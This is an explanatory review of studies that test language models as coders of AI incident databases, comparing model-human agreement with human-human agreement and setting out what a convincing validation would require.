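On the EU AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight models (Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) had a kappa below zero, which is worse than chance. With only 10 incidents, a difference of two can turn a positive kappa negative. For example, if the consensus and a model each label five incidents high risk and five limited risk, kappa is 0.2 when they agree on six incidents and −0.2 when they agree on four.

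Still, all eight models did badly on this taxonomy, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Of their errors, 43% were too high and 57% too low, so the models were not simply too strict or too lenient. MIT thinks they had trouble telling the definitions of the levels apart. For example, a coder could call the invented triage chatbot limited risk because it is a chatbot, or high risk because it influences how soon a patient gets care. The coder would need to consult the law to decide, because the news story doesn't contain the answer.

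MIT then had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasons for their risk levels, especially where the models differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. The team tested each clarification separately, then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies.

However, the team tuned the prompt on the same 10 incidents that it used to measure the improvement, so some of the clarifications may fit only those incidents. MIT acknowledges this and plans to set aside a group of human-reviewed incidents for future checks.

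#### Consistency between runs

MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same rating 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Yet Haiku 4.5 was among the three models that most clearly beat the reviewers on harm severity. A model can therefore agree fairly well with people overall and still code many incidents differently when run again.

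#### The larger study

MIT announced a validation study with more incidents and said it would reclassify the whole database with the new model and prompts. The study does not seem to have appeared yet. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker's main page, still said in November 2026 that a systematic validation study "has not yet been completed".

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, though, tells users on the tracker's search page that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The pilot appears to be the only published support for this claim. Its comparison covered 10 of the tracker's 1,600 incidents, and the two experts' kappa on severity, which users can filter by, was 0.31.

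### Self-driving cars and chatbots

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a model to find incidents that fit one precise question, rather than to place every incident in a taxonomy. They tested it on two questions, one about self-driving cars that cause injury or property damage and one about chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it.

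Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, labeled each incident "true", "false" or "indeterminate" on two questions: whether it involved the right subject (such as a self-driving car), and whether the harmful event had happened. An incident was a full match only if both labels were "true". By default, the model received only the database's title and description of the incident and the names of the parties involved, not the news articles.

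Three people rated a sample of incidents for the question on cars, and four people did so for the question on chatbots, all without seeing the model's answers. The table gives the average kappa over all pairs of raters.

| | Cars: model and person | Cars: two people | Chatbots: model and person | Chatbots: two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right subject | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Harmful event | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
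| Full match | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

For both questions, the model agreed with people on full matches better than the people agreed with each other. But it was much worse than people at deciding whether a self-driving car had caused injury or damage, and somewhat worse at recognising the right subject in the chatbot incidents.

One likely reason the model could do badly on one of the two parts and well on the whole is that a full match ignores the difference between "false" and "indeterminate". Suppose a report says that a driverless car blocked an ambulance, and doesn't mention any injury. A person might answer "false" and the model "indeterminate", since it was prompted to prefer that answer when in doubt. The two disagree about the harmful event, but they agree that the incident is not a full match. The published averages don't show how many of the disagreements were between these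 two answers.

On the chatbot question, one person's full matches agreed perfectly with the model's, which happened with no other pair of raters. Mengesha and colleagues suspect label leakage, meaning that this person may have seen the model's answers while rating. If the average of 0.81 comes from four pairs and one of them scored 1, the other three averaged about 0.75. That is still above the 0.68 between people, but by a smaller margin.

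They describe the test as a sanity check because it ran one model once and used only a handful of raters. For a stronger test, they recommend a second run, a second model and at least five raters per question. A newer model might do better than Claude 3.5 Haiku, especially if it could read the articles.

### What happened after the incident

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used GPT-5-mini to code how companies, courts and regulators responded to AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor, with one news article for each. The model first listed the actions each article reported, such as an apology or a lawsuit. It then used this list to choose up to five of 32 response types.

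Two annotators labelled 300 of these records following the same instructions. Because each record can have several labels, the team measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both coders used divided by the number at least one of them used. If one coder picks "incident investigation" and "court intervention", and the other picks "incident investigation" and "denial", they share one label out of three, so the index is 0.33.

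| | Two annotators | Model and annotator 1 | Model and annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, all labels pooled | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Kappa, pooled over the 32 labels | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Records with identical labels, out of 300 | 81 | 145 | 165 |
| Lowest kappa for a single label | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

The model agreed more with each annotator than the annotators did with each other, and the number of labels each assigned helps to explain why. Judging by the published totals, annotator 1 assigned 1,083 labels, the model 1,100 and annotator 2 1,265. Annotator 2 chose 1,059 of the model's 1,100 labels (96%) and about 200 others. Much of the disagreement between the annotators therefore came from annotator 2 assigning more labels, and the model's total fell between theirs.

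Agreement was far lower on some labels. For "conflict of interest protections", kappa was 0.17 between the annotators and 0.21 between the model and annotator 1. The sample was designed to include at least 10 records with each label where that many existed, so the figures for the rarest labels are based on very few cases. But an analyst could not rely on either the model or a single person to measure how often companies respond to an incident by dealing with conflicts of interest.

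#### What the annotators saw

The annotators didn't see the labels chosen by the model or by each other, but they read the model's list of actions instead of the news articles. If the model had missed or misreported an action, all three coders would have worked from the same mistake, and their agreement would not have dropped.

Suppose an article says that a hospital "is said to be reviewing" its triage chatbot, and the model lists this as "the hospital reviewed the chatbot". Both annotators and the model could then choose "incident investigation", although nobody has confirmed an investigation.

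The team checked the lists separately, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Claude compared 375 listed actions from a random sample of 100 articles with the full text and found 325 (86.7%) faithful. Most of the others had dropped a hedge or an attribution, as in the example, and the errors were concentrated in articles that weren't in English. In 26 cases GPT-5-mini had found no response, and Claude agreed every time. The check measures how often the listed actions are accurate but not how many actions GPT-5-mini missed, and Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the completeness of this step.

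### When researchers mark the model's answers

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to answer three increasingly difficult questions about incidents in the AI Incident Database: whether an incident had happened at work, which work tasks the AI system was used for, and whether particular traits of the system had caused the incident. Two researchers checked 100 incidents for each question.

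| What the model had to decide | Kappa between the researchers | Model, first prompt | Model, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen at work? | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Which work tasks involved AI? | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Which traits caused the incident? | 0.87 | 0.90 | not revised |

Only the first task tested independent coding. The researchers labelled the incidents themselves, reached a consensus and then compared it with the model's answers. With the first prompt, the model agreed with the consensus less than the researchers had agreed with each other, so they looked for the main sources of error, added rules to prevent them, and ran the model again on the same 100 incidents. As in the MIT pilot, the improved score shows how well the prompt fits incidents the team had already studied.

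For the other two tasks, the researchers read the model's answers and recorded whether they agreed. This is an easier test than independent coding, as was the FDA expert's review of MedDRA codes on the PatientsLikeMe website.

The researchers could see the model's reasoning, which matters most for the third task, a judgement about cause. The model had to decide, for example, whether an incident would still have happened if the system had been practical instead of imaginative. News stories rarely contain enough information to decide this, and coders usually agree less about causes than about plain facts. A kappa of 0.90 is therefore surprisingly high, probably partly because the researchers saw the model's reasoning.

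De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues rely on this step for their main conclusion, that a mismatch between a system's traits and the traits workers prefer caused 179 of 214 workplace incidents (84%). To test that figure, two people would need to read the articles and judge the cause of each incident before seeing the model's answers.

### The newest comparison

The most recent model with a published test is Claude Opus 5.5. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used it to code 9,001 incidents from the three public collections for comparison with the risks companies disclose to investors. The model had to give a supporting quotation and an explanation for every label. On 100 incidents, its kappa with a human coder was 0.92 across all labels.

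This is the highest figure for independent labels in any of these studies, but the study used only one human coder, so nobody knows how well two people would have agreed. Averaging over the labels also hides differences between them. Some are company names, which a news story usually states, and others require interpretation.

A second comparison gives separate figures for each label. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents in three runs.

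| Label | Kappa between the two models, lowest and highest run |
|---|---|
| Company that provided the system | 0.86–0.92 |
| Type of risk (24 options) | 0.88–0.90 |
| Who suffered the harm | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm arose (the system's capabilities, its interaction with people, or its effects on society) | 0.73–0.80 |
| Organisation that used the system | 0.66–0.84 |

The models agreed well on who provided the system and less well on who deployed it. News stories tend to name the maker of a well-known chatbot, but deciding who counts as a deployer requires a definition. Allmendinger and colleagues use the definition in the EU AI Act, which excludes people who use a system privately. The AI Incident Database uses the term more loosely, and in one incident it lists hackers as deployers because they exploited a Meta system.

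The result for type of risk is encouraging because the 24 options are the same MIT subdomains on which some models in the June pilot fell slightly short. A detailed codebook and newer models may both have helped. But two Claude models probably share some biases, so they can agree on the same mistake. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) has a similar weakness, since it uses agreement between three models from different companies as a sign of confidence in its labels.

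#### How well people do without a model

For comparison, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, had people code 1,331 incidents involving children. Pilot coding helped refine the codebook, and then two team members coded each incident independently. On a random sample of 150 incidents, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode (how the system or its use went wrong). When it was unclear from a report whether harm had occurred, coders could flag the incident for a plausible worst case, and kappa for this flag was 0.58.

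Jiao and colleagues follow a convention that firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80, so they call all their findings about failure modes provisional. The coders had the most difficulty distinguishing improper use from malicious use, and breaches of social norms from breaches of governance rules.

They also had to choose one primary failure for each incident, which can be hard even when the facts are clear. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The team coded this as a reliability failure of the system. It also noted that nobody had been required to confirm the alarm before the police responded, but did not count this. Another coder could reasonably choose the lack of required confirmation as the primary failure.

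A model that coded failure modes would have to make the same choices. None of the studies above tested a model on a comparable task against people who worked independently.

### How the OECD monitor labels incidents

The OECD's monitor relies on models more than any of these projects, because it uses them to decide which events enter the collection at all. According to the OECD, the process has worked like this since November 2024:

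1. GPT-4o mini, a small model, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards.
2. GPT-4o, a larger model, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The same two models classify each news article about the event, and the most common label wins.
4. A third model, o3-mini, reads three articles from different outlets and writes the title and summary. It also fills in the type of harm, the severity, the people affected and the country.
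5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

OpenAI released all three models in 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. The OECD is also using this process to relabel entries from before November 2024, which should make the older and newer data more consistent.

The first step is the riskiest for events that are hard to recognise from a summary. If GPT-4o mini discards a real incident, the larger model cannot correct the mistake. False alarms can also make up a large share of the entries, because so few events qualify. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 events analysed in a day are real incidents or hazards, and the process finds all of them but wrongly keeps 1% of the other 980. It would add about 30 entries that day, of which about a third would be wrong.

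The fourth step fixes the details early, because the model writes the summary and rates the severity when the event enters the monitor, usually within days. If the man in the triage story died three weeks later, his entry could still describe a heart attack that he survived.

The OECD publishes no accuracy or agreement figures for any of these steps. It warns that entries may contain errors and omissions and that it does not independently verify information from the news outlets. That warning covers mistakes by journalists, but readers also need to know how often the models misread a correct article.

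*AI Harmonics* (2025) argues that the monitor often records the people affected inconsistently, particularly in complex or poorly reported incidents, and uses AIAAIC's data instead. Mengesha and colleagues noticed that some entries describe a general pattern or a potential weakness rather than a single incident. They also expect the four-day window to split some incidents into several entries, although the fifth step should catch some of these.

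Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's records again for whether harm had occurred and whether AI had contributed, and ended up with 6,129 incidents. A few months earlier, Mengesha and colleagues had counted 9,218 in the monitor. The difference shows that the number of incidents depends heavily on who processes the records. It is not an error rate, because Allmendinger and colleagues also merged duplicates and moved some records to matching entries from the other two databases.

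Policy researchers also use the labels. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks which themes are receiving more or less coverage. People could measure how far such trends reflect the models' errors by coding a random sample of a few hundred events, including some that the first model discarded, without seeing the models' labels.

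### Early studies with GPT-4

*Advancing AI Incidents Classification* (Chen, Do and colleagues, 2025), now mainly of historical interest, compared GPT-4 with manual coding on 17 incidents. The model sometimes invented categories until the team gave it step-by-step instructions. Adding worked examples to the prompt brought its codes closer to the human ones.

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 200 AIAAIC incidents. The model identified what was done to repair the harm with 87% accuracy and who did it with 79%. Human coders' agreement was 93% and 90%, so the model was clearly worse than people, especially at identifying who had acted. Newer models have matched or beaten human agreement on similar tasks, as GPT-5-mini did when coding responses to incidents.

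### Which categories models code well

The table lists the comparisons in which people gave their own labels. The figures are kappas unless marked otherwise, and they can't be ranked because the taxonomies, samples and measures differ.

| Study and label | Model | Incidents | Between people | Model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative: harm severity | Eight models | 10 | 0.31 (weighted) | Several models at or above 0.31 |
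| MIT AI Risk Initiative: EU AI Act risk level | Eight models | 10 | 0.56 (weighted) | Four below 0; Opus 4.6 at or above 0.56 with a revised prompt |
| Mengesha and colleagues: injury or damage by self-driving cars | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Stratified sample | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Mengesha and colleagues: full match, cars | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Stratified sample | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Mengesha and colleagues: full match, chatbots | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Stratified sample | 0.68 | 0.81 |
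| Popchanovska and colleagues: responses | GPT-5-mini | 300 | 0.66 (Jaccard) | 0.76 and 0.81 (Jaccard) |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues: at work or not | GPT-5 | 100 | 0.79 | 0.66, then 0.85 with a revised prompt |
| Allmendinger and colleagues: all labels | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | One coder only | 0.92 |
| Xiao and colleagues: repairs | GPT-4 Turbo | 200 | 93% | 87% |
| Jiao and colleagues: harm; failure mode | None | 150 | 0.73; 0.67 (alpha) | No model tested |

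Models do best when the answer appears in the narrative. They can usually identify which company made a system, whether an incident happened at work and what broad kind of risk it involved. The newest models probably code labels like these about as consistently as careful people do, and they can code thousands of incidents.

Language models do worse when the answer depends on a definition from outside the narrative, such as the EU AI Act's risk levels or the meaning of "deployer". These errors seem the easiest to fix. In the MIT pilot and the study of workplace incidents, adding a few rules raised agreement to at least the level of the human reviewers, though neither team has shown that the gain holds for new incidents.

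Severity is harder to code because people disagree about it too. MIT's two reviewers had the same reports and instructions, but their agreement was only 0.31. A better prompt could teach a model to copy one reviewer, but someone first has to decide which reviewer is right. Rare labels are a problem for both people and models, and a good average can hide this problem completely, as the coding of responses to incidents shows.

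The technical cause of a failure is the category engineers would most like to count, but it is the least tested. MIT's causal taxonomy covers who or what was the main cause, intent and timing, but not what went wrong inside the system. The study of workplace incidents covered causes in more detail, but its researchers had read the model's answer first. If a model coded the triage story as a faulty software change, a reader could not use any of these studies to judge how likely that code was to be correct.

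## Whether matching human agreement is enough

In several tests of AI incident coding, a language model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative concluded from its pilot that coding by models has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline". If that is right, a database could let a model replace its human coders. The argument for doing so has five premises:

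1. Most incident categories have no answer key, so the agreement between careful people is the right standard for a model.
2. The model's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other are the same kind of measurement.
3. The test covers enough incidents to rule out luck.
4. The result also holds for incidents outside the test.
5. The model's mistakes do no more harm than people's mistakes would.

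### The best evidence for replacement

The strongest support comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. All three were doctoral students, and each coded every text separately. Thirteen models coded the same texts with the same codebooks. Each decision was yes or no, such as whether a text was about gun control.

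| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Agreement between model and people (alpha), 12 of the 13 models | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one person when the other two agreed | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Models' agreement with one person when the other two disagreed | 0.66 | 0.65 |

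Only Mistral 7B, the oldest model, did clearly worse than the rest. The weakest of the other 12 also fell well short of people on the first group of tasks. Models and people had trouble with the same texts. In that group, two models picked at random would differ on about 8% of the texts on which all three people agreed, and on about 25% of the texts on which the people disagreed.

If a model and a person code the triage story differently, other people would probably have disagreed about it too, so the person's code isn't automatically the right one. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the three doctoral students much less than the recent models did, so the case for replacing human coders with a model depends on which coders it would replace.

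The three coders had no training, practice round or discussion, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The results are therefore weaker evidence for replacing a well-trained team, such as the experts who classified suicidal events for the FDA.

### A low bar, or the limit of the text?

When human reviewers often disagree, a model can agree with them as often as they agree with each other and still often be wrong. In the MIT pilot, for example, the two reviewers often disagreed on severity (weighted kappa of 0.31).

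The best argument that matching human agreement is enough is that the reports may not contain the information needed to do better. For example, the triage story leaves out how badly the heart attack damaged the man's health, so anyone who rates the severity of the harm has to guess.

A team can test whether low agreement comes from the codebook or the texts by improving the codebook and having people code the same texts again. Nakamura and colleagues did this for one of their tasks, on whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. With clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Some of the rise may have come from people seeing the texts a second time, but 0.27 was probably not the highest agreement possible on those texts. If the team had accepted a model because it matched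 people at 0.27, nobody would have had a reason to fix the codebook.

Human coders also help find problems in the codebook. Halterman and Keith point out in *What is a protest anyway?* that human annotators would ask what an unclear category means, whereas a model can apply it without flagging the problem. A team that replaces its coders early no longer gets those questions. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models and having people read the texts on which the models disagree. This is only a partial substitute, because it won't reveal an unclear rule that every model interprets the same way.

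Some incidents will stay ambiguous under any codebook. If 20 of 100 incidents are clearly severe and another 30 could go either way, reporting a range of 20% to 50% is more honest than reporting a single figure from a model.

### Individuals and a consensus

The 0.31 came from comparing the two reviewers' separate answers, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative scored the models against the answers the reviewers agreed on after discussion. This difference can favour the models.

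Suppose two people answer a yes-or-no question about 100 incidents, and "yes" is correct for half of them. Each person is right on 80 incidents, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64 and both are wrong on 4, so they agree on 68. They then discuss the other 32 and, in this example, always reach the right answer, so their consensus is right on 96.

| Comparison | Same answer, out of 100 | Kappa |
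|---|---|---|
| The two people, before discussion | 68 | 0.36 |
| A model that is right 80% of the time, with one person | 68 | 0.36 |
| The same model, with the consensus | 78 | 0.55 |
| A model that is right 70% of the time, with one person | 62 | 0.24 |
| The same model, with the consensus | 68 | 0.37 |

The weaker model makes 30 mistakes where a person makes 20, yet it appears to match human agreement. The size of this advantage depends on how often the two people reach the right category by discussing their differences. If they tossed a coin instead, the consensus would be right on only 80 incidents, and the better model would agree with it on 68.

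A consensus can also put a model at a disadvantage. During their discussion, the reviewers may adopt a rule that isn't in the codebook, and the model then has to code the reports without it.

The pilot's reviewers recorded their separate answers, so MIT could compare each model with each reviewer without new coding. Another fair comparison would have a third person, who took no part in the discussion, code the same reports, and would score both that person and the model against the consensus. In the example, a third person who was right 80% of the time would also score 78.

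### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test that compares like with like. It needs at least three people, who usually have to code 50 to 100 of the same items:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, work out how many of the other people that person agreed with, and how many of them the model agreed with.
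2. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the money and time that the model saves.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

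Suppose three reviewers code 100 incidents, and the team sets reviewer A aside. The model and A do equally well on 70 incidents, the model does better on 12, and A does better on 18. The model therefore does at least as well as A on 82% of incidents, and A does at least as well as the model on 88%. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for expert reviewers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model wins against A with a margin of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.006) but not with 0.1 (p ≈ 0.23).

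A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. That may be a sensible trade-off for a company sorting customer comments. A smaller margin would be safer for public statistics on AI harm, and Calderon and colleagues accept that how serious mistakes would be is a reason to choose a different margin.

In their experiments, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets, but the results varied within a single dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on features involving colour, such as the number of colours, but struggled with features involving shape.

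The original test works only if the same people code every item, which is inconvenient for an incident database with a changing team. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their version repeatedly draws three human codes for each item, replaces one with the model's code, and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than a set margin. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of the model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompt.

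One of these datasets had known correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can pick out adequate coders, at least on a task with clear answers.

The test can't make up for poor human coding. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when agreement between people was below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. They also warn that the test can't detect mistakes that the model and the people share.

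Most validations of AI incident coding couldn't have used either version of the test, because they had only one or two human coders. Calderon and colleagues advise against using two, since the test then shows only whether the model resembles one of them more than the other. The validations by Mengesha and colleagues, which had three and four raters, came closest to qualifying.

### How many incidents a test needs

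If a model matches the consensus on 7 of 10 incidents, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. The table gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals for larger samples with the same 70% agreement.

| Incidents in the test | Matches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40%–89% |
| 50 | 35 | 56%–81% |
| 200 | 140 | 63%–76% |
| 800 | 560 | 67%–73% |

With 10 incidents, a model whose true agreement is only 50% would still get 7 or more matches about one time in six.

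The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges this uncertainty. It treats differences of one or two incidents as noise, and chose its preferred model based on patterns across all five taxonomies. The severity sample is larger, at 100 ratings, but it covers only 10 incidents, with 10 ratings for each. A model that misreads one report may get several of its ratings wrong, so the sample provides less information than 100 separate incidents would.

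To show that a model is about as good as a person, a team first has to decide how large a shortfall would matter. In the earlier example, the people and the model are each right 80% of the time. The team compares how often the model agrees with one person and how often a second person agrees with that same person. With a standard one-sided test at the 5% level, the team needs about 200 incidents for an 80% chance of showing that the model's agreement rate is less than 10 percentage points below the second person's. For a limit of 5 points, it needs about 800.

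These numbers are higher than the roughly 100 items that Omar and colleagues often found sufficient. In their simulations, 88% of the models that were more accurate than people passed with 100 items. Showing that a model is no worse than people takes more items when the two are equally accurate.

Testing rare categories requires an even larger sample, because a random sample of 200 incidents would contain only about six from a category that makes up 3% of the database. The pilot used ten incidents with one label each, so it left at least 14 of MIT's 24 subdomains untested.

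A proper test is feasible, though. If an incident takes 20 minutes to code, three people would need 200 hours in total to each code the same 200 incidents. One person would need more than 530 hours to code all 1,600 incidents in MIT's tracker.

### New incidents and other categories

MIT tuned and tested its prompt on the same 10 incidents. The team compared six revised prompts and kept the one with the highest score, which may have scored well partly by chance.

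Suppose six prompts would each match the consensus on 60% of all incidents in the database. On a sample of 10 incidents, their scores will differ by chance. If the scores were independent, the best of the six would match about 8 incidents on average, rather than the 6 expected from any one prompt. Real prompts share most of their wording, so their scores would be correlated and the best score would be less inflated. Picking the best of eight models on the same incidents inflates it further.

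MIT's changes to the prompt clarified the definitions of the EU AI Act's risk levels, and clearer definitions should help with any incident. Nakamura and colleagues found that clear classification rules generally raised models' agreement with people. Some of the gain will therefore probably carry over to new incidents, but measuring how much requires incidents that weren't used to write the prompt. These should include recent ones, because new AI products fail in ways that older incidents don't cover.

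A model's success on one category is also weak evidence that it will succeed on another. In the experiments by Omar and colleagues, every model passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews and none passed on one about persuasion. Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model or prompt. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026), which tested models as replacements for one human coder, concludes that nobody can reliably assume a model will be an adequate substitute. A model's good score for identifying the company behind a chatbot therefore doesn't justify using it to code causes.

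### One mistake, repeated across the archive

Two coders can agree equally often with other people and still produce very different totals. Suppose 200 stories like the triage case could each be coded as "system failure" or "overreliance". People choose "system failure" half the time, independently of each other, and a model chooses it every time. A person and the model would each agree with another person on about half the stories, but the person would code about 100 as "system failure" and the model would code all 200 that way.

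| | Two people | The model and one person |
|---|---|---|
| Stories with the same code | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kappa | About 0 | 0 |
| Total coded "system failure" | About 100 for each person | 200 for the model |

By either measure, the model agrees with human coders as well as they agree with each other, but it codes twice as many reports as system failures as they do. This happens because differences among human coders partly cancel in the total, while the model's differences from them tend to go in the same direction and add up.

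Human coders' errors don't always cancel out. A bad codebook rule can lead the whole team to the same mistake, and coders who share a profession and a training course are less likely to err in different directions. A model's bias may at least be stable. Mengesha and colleagues argue that when biases don't change, estimates of trends are more reliable than absolute values. For example, a model that counts twice the true number of system failures every year will still correctly show a 10% rise.

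That defence fails if the mistakes are more common in one of the groups an analyst compares. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), even a model with 95% accuracy can seriously bias a study in this way. For example, a database might have 1,000 incidents, 100 of them involving company X. For both X and the other companies, half the incidents are malfunctions and half are misuse. A model codes every incident correctly except X's 50 cases of misuse, which it labels as malfunctions. Its accuracy is 95%, but all of X's incidents now appear to be malfunctions, compared with half of the other companies' incidents.

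Such an extreme case is unlikely, but a milder version is plausible. Reports about a famous company may be longer, or written by more critical journalists, and the tone may affect how a model codes them.

### When several models share a mistake

Taking the majority answer from several models would remove many errors if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this happens, using two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions and looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

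| | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more of the same mistakes. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. If this still holds, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a vote among them will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

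Majority voting can fail when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including about 14% where the vote was wrong.

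Shared mistakes also undermine the use of one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the answer key, weaker models looked more accurate than they were, because any mistake they shared with the strong model counted as correct.

These results come mostly from exam questions, where one wrong option may be especially tempting, and nobody has measured shared mistakes in the same way for AI incidents. People also choose tempting wrong answers, so random choice is too low a baseline for judging how often models share mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did, but coding is a different kind of task. A fairer test would have several people and several models code incidents whose causes later investigations established, and compare how often each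 group agreed on a wrong cause.

### Conclusions that depend on the model

Models also differ enough to change a study's results. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing a particular pattern of errors.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether replacing human labels with a model's changes a study's conclusions. They had 18 models code the texts from 37 social science tasks, using several prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and once with a model's labels, and compared the conclusions.

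Labels from GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Averaging the error rates for the two kinds of case gives an overall risk of 31%, compared with 53% for completely random labels.

High accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't remove it. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk could be much greater if someone chose a combination to get the result they wanted. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination produced one. With only the seven best models, this was still possible for about 70%.

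Baumann and colleagues also report that the type of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. Prompts could still matter, because the statistical model explained only 15% of the total variation and included whether a prompt was detailed or had examples, but not its exact wording.

Card, in *Language Model Hacking*, accepts that results vary widely with the choice of model and prompt but raises several objections to the headline figures:

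- The study treats human labels as the truth, although a good model may sometimes be more reliable than the original annotators.
- Many hypotheses are artificial, such as whether texts that contain a certain word get a label more often. The word itself may influence the model.
- Results close to the threshold for significance are fragile whoever does the coding.
- For a large, well-known effect, it would be much harder to get a false negative from a good model and a reasonable prompt.

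These objections make 31% a poor estimate of the risk in a typical study. The models are also old, and current ones should do better. Baumann and colleagues compared the models only with random baselines, not with a second team of people. Such a team would also have reached some different conclusions from the first, and without knowing how many, nobody can tell how much of the 31% is specific to models. They also found no link between the risk and how well people agreed on a task, but they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so they were unlikely to find one.

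The main finding still matters for AI incidents because many categories contain few cases. If an analyst compares 12 cases of overreliance in health care with 6 in finance, a model that moves three or four cases to a different category can change the conclusion.

### What a convincing validation would include

A team that wants to replace human coders with a model could answer most of these objections with one well-planned study. It would meet these conditions:

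- **A tested codebook.** People use it on a pilot sample and revise it until clearer rules no longer improve their agreement. The team reports that agreement for each category.
- **At least three trained people.** They code independently and don't see the model's answers or its summaries of the reports.
- **A fair comparison.** The team measures the model and each person against the same other people. If it uses a consensus, it also scores someone who had no part in reaching it.
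- **Enough incidents.** The team sets the largest acceptable shortfall in advance. About 200 randomly chosen incidents can test a limit of 10 percentage points, with extra cases for rare categories.
- **Unseen incidents.** The team fixes the model, prompt and settings before anyone runs them on the test sample, which includes recent incidents.
- **The direction of errors.** For each category, the team reports how many incidents the model wrongly added and how many it missed. It repeats this for any groups that analysts will compare, such as companies, years or languages.
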